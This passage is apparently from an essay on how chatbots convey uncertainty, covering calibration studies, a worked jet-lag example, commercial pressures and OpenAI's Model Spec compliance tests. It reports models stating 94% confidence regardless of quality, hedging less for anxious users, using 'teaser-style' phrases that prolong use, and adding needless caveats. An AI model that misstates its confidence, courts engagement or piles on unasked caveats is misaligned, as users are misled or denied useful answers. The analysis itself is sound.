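Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 70% are right, and 60% confident in each of another 40, of which 55% are right. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 percentage points.

People's confidence was much less accurate than the models' own, mainly because people overestimated how often the answers were right. The models were also overconfident on multiple-choice questions, so copying their confidence would not have made people perfectly calibrated. But the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, and their usual explanations didn't convey it.

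Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a problem for any chatbot that tries to earn trust by explaining more. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, but the result shows that hedges can improve people's judgement if they appear on the answers the model is less confident about.

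It is less certain whether chatbots hedge the right answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several tests of how models express doubt. In one, models stated an average confidence of 94% in their step-by-step explanations, regardless of quality. In another, models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more severe or the user sounded anxious. That is the opposite of what the rule above recommends, since those users may have the most to lose from a mistake. Leaving out the doubt altogether could make a frightened person more likely to rely on a wrong answer, though it might still be kind to spare them some numbers.

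Warnings about a whole answer can also make people less confident in their own judgement. In the trial by Villavicencio and colleagues, a single uncertainty score lowered people's confidence in their final answers without making those answers more accurate. Hedges throughout an answer might likewise make readers less sure of everything, including the parts they had understood correctly.

### One question, three answers

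Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether melatonin helps with jet lag and whether they can buy more in London without a prescription. The chatbot has good evidence for saying that melatonin helps, but it wrongly says they can buy it without a prescription. Melatonin is a prescription-only medicine in Britain.

| Wording | Answer |
|---|---|
| Confident | "Melatonin helps with jet lag. Take it at bedtime once you arrive. You can buy more in London without a prescription." |
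| Hedged throughout | "Melatonin may help some people with jet lag. It is possibly best taken around bedtime. You might be able to buy more in London without a prescription, but please consult a professional." |
| Hedged on the doubtful claim | "Melatonin helps with jet lag. Take it at bedtime once you arrive. I think you can buy more in London without a prescription, but I'm not sure, because the rules differ between countries. Check the NHS page on melatonin before you leave." |

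Most travellers who read the confident answer will probably accept both claims. The answer doesn't distinguish the medical evidence from the guess about British law, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Someone who takes only two tablets and plans to buy the rest has relied too much on the chatbot.

The answer with hedges throughout should reduce overreliance on the false claim, but it may also make people doubt that melatonin works. Its hedges are mostly impersonal, the kind that had no clear effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so some readers may ignore them. Readers who take them seriously have three claims to check and no indication of which to check first. The advice to consult a professional doesn't help much either, since a pharmacist in their home country may not know the rules in Britain.

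The third answer is the most likely to produce calibrated reliance, because the traveller can accept the advice about bedtime and check a single claim on a named page. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of long chatbot answers, describes the user's task as locating, evaluating and responding to uncertainty. The third answer tells the traveller which claim is uncertain, why, and what to do about it. Even without opening the page, the traveller might pack a few extra tablets because of the warning.

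The evidence for hedging a single claim is indirect, because Kim and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues tested hedges on whole answers. This kind of hedging also depends on the model having some sign that the claim about London is doubtful. If the model hedged the advice about bedtime instead, the false claim would look more reliable than before. The reference to the NHS could also reassure people who never open the page, as links reassured many of CNTI's participants.

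The chatbot could also leave out its guess and write only that it doesn't know whether travellers need a prescription. If the guess would be wrong, this is the better response under OpenAI's 2024 ranking, which places giving no answer above giving a hedged wrong answer. The traveller would lose little without the guess, because they have to check the rule anyway.

### Directness, caveats and commercial incentives

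Companies respond when users complain that a chatbot didn't answer their question. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" and reflected user feedback. The reduction in overly declarative phrasing suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply trying to make answers sound more certain. But users notice when a caveat annoys them and may never learn that a missing one would have saved them from an error, so their feedback is likely to reflect the drawbacks of caveats more fully than the benefits.

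The same problem can affect training, because a rater who doesn't know the truth may prefer a clear wrong answer to a hesitant right one. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 review that found models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty.

Companies also have reasons to keep people talking to their chatbots. Later in March 2026, OpenAI reduced GPT-5.3 Instant's use of "teaser-style" phrases such as "You'll never believe...", which might have encouraged users to ask for more. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it intends to optimise for users' benefit, not for revenue or time spent on its products. Anthropic writes in its constitution that commercial success pays for research and gives it more influence over the industry, and that it wants people to return to Claude only because Claude is of real value to them.

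Some commercial incentives discourage overconfidence. A business that loses money because of a false answer may move to a more reliable chatbot, and one that has to check every answer may decide the tool isn't worth buying. This pressure is weaker from private users who never learn that an answer was wrong.

Some recent changes to chatbots may help users judge answers without adding warnings. According to Releasebot, in October 2026 OpenAI made GPT-6's replies shorter and less flattering for people using ChatGPT without paying or signing in, and for those on its cheaper Go plan. If long explanations make users too confident in an answer, shorter replies could reduce that confidence. But shortening a reply could also remove the sentence that explains why a claim is doubtful.

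A good objection to putting caveats on every answer is that adults know chatbots make mistakes and may find constant reminders patronising. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Anthropic describes needless caveats as a familiar failure of overcautious models and regards excessive caution as a real risk.

The objection is much weaker against a caveat that tells people something they don't know. A traveller may know that chatbots can be wrong but not that melatonin needs a prescription in some countries. Telling them respects their judgement by giving them what they need to use it. A general reminder to consult a professional is much less informative, and it may protect the company from blame more than it protects the user from a mistake.

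A chatbot that only follows users' stated wishes could leave them worse informed, because someone who never asks for sources or opposing views may not know that they need them. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises, such as the one in NewsGuard's question about which river Ukrainians had died in. Correcting the premise interrupts the user's request, but it gives them a chance to ask a better question.

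### Whether deployed models follow the documents

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that people can only find out how closely they do by using them. OpenAI itself has published the most detailed figures. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six models in March on 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the document. GPT-5 Thinking, one of the six, also graded each reply from 1 to 7. Guo and Wolfe took the median of five scores and counted only a 6 or 7 as compliance.

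| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newer models generally did better than GPT-4o, but part of that improvement may reflect changes to the Model Spec after OpenAI trained the older ones. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest. It was also the grader and may have favoured its own replies, although its lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking is small enough to be due to chance. Guo and Wolfe checked the scoring instructions against human judgements. They advise readers not to take the absolute percentages too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such questions come up.

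The overall score is a weak measure of hedging. The test has 596 prompts for 225 parts, an average of fewer than three each, so a model could fail every prompt about expressing uncertainty and lose less than a percentage point. The test also used simple everyday conversations, and it came before GPT-6 and the October revision of the Model Spec.

Anthropic's test, Constitutional Adherence, covers honesty and six other themes. According to notes published as *Claude's Constitution*, the test is meant to show openly where Claude's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. Like OpenAI, Anthropic is assessing its own model against its own document.

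OpenAI wants models to be open about uncertainty, which seems to conflict with GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate of guessing in an independent test by Artificial Analysis. But that test measured whether the model declined to answer, not how it worded its guesses. A better test would take ordinary answers, label each claim as true or false, and report how often the chatbot hedged each kind. A chatbot that hedged 60% of its false claims and 5% of its true ones would give users useful warnings, while one that hedged 30% of both would only make them less sure.
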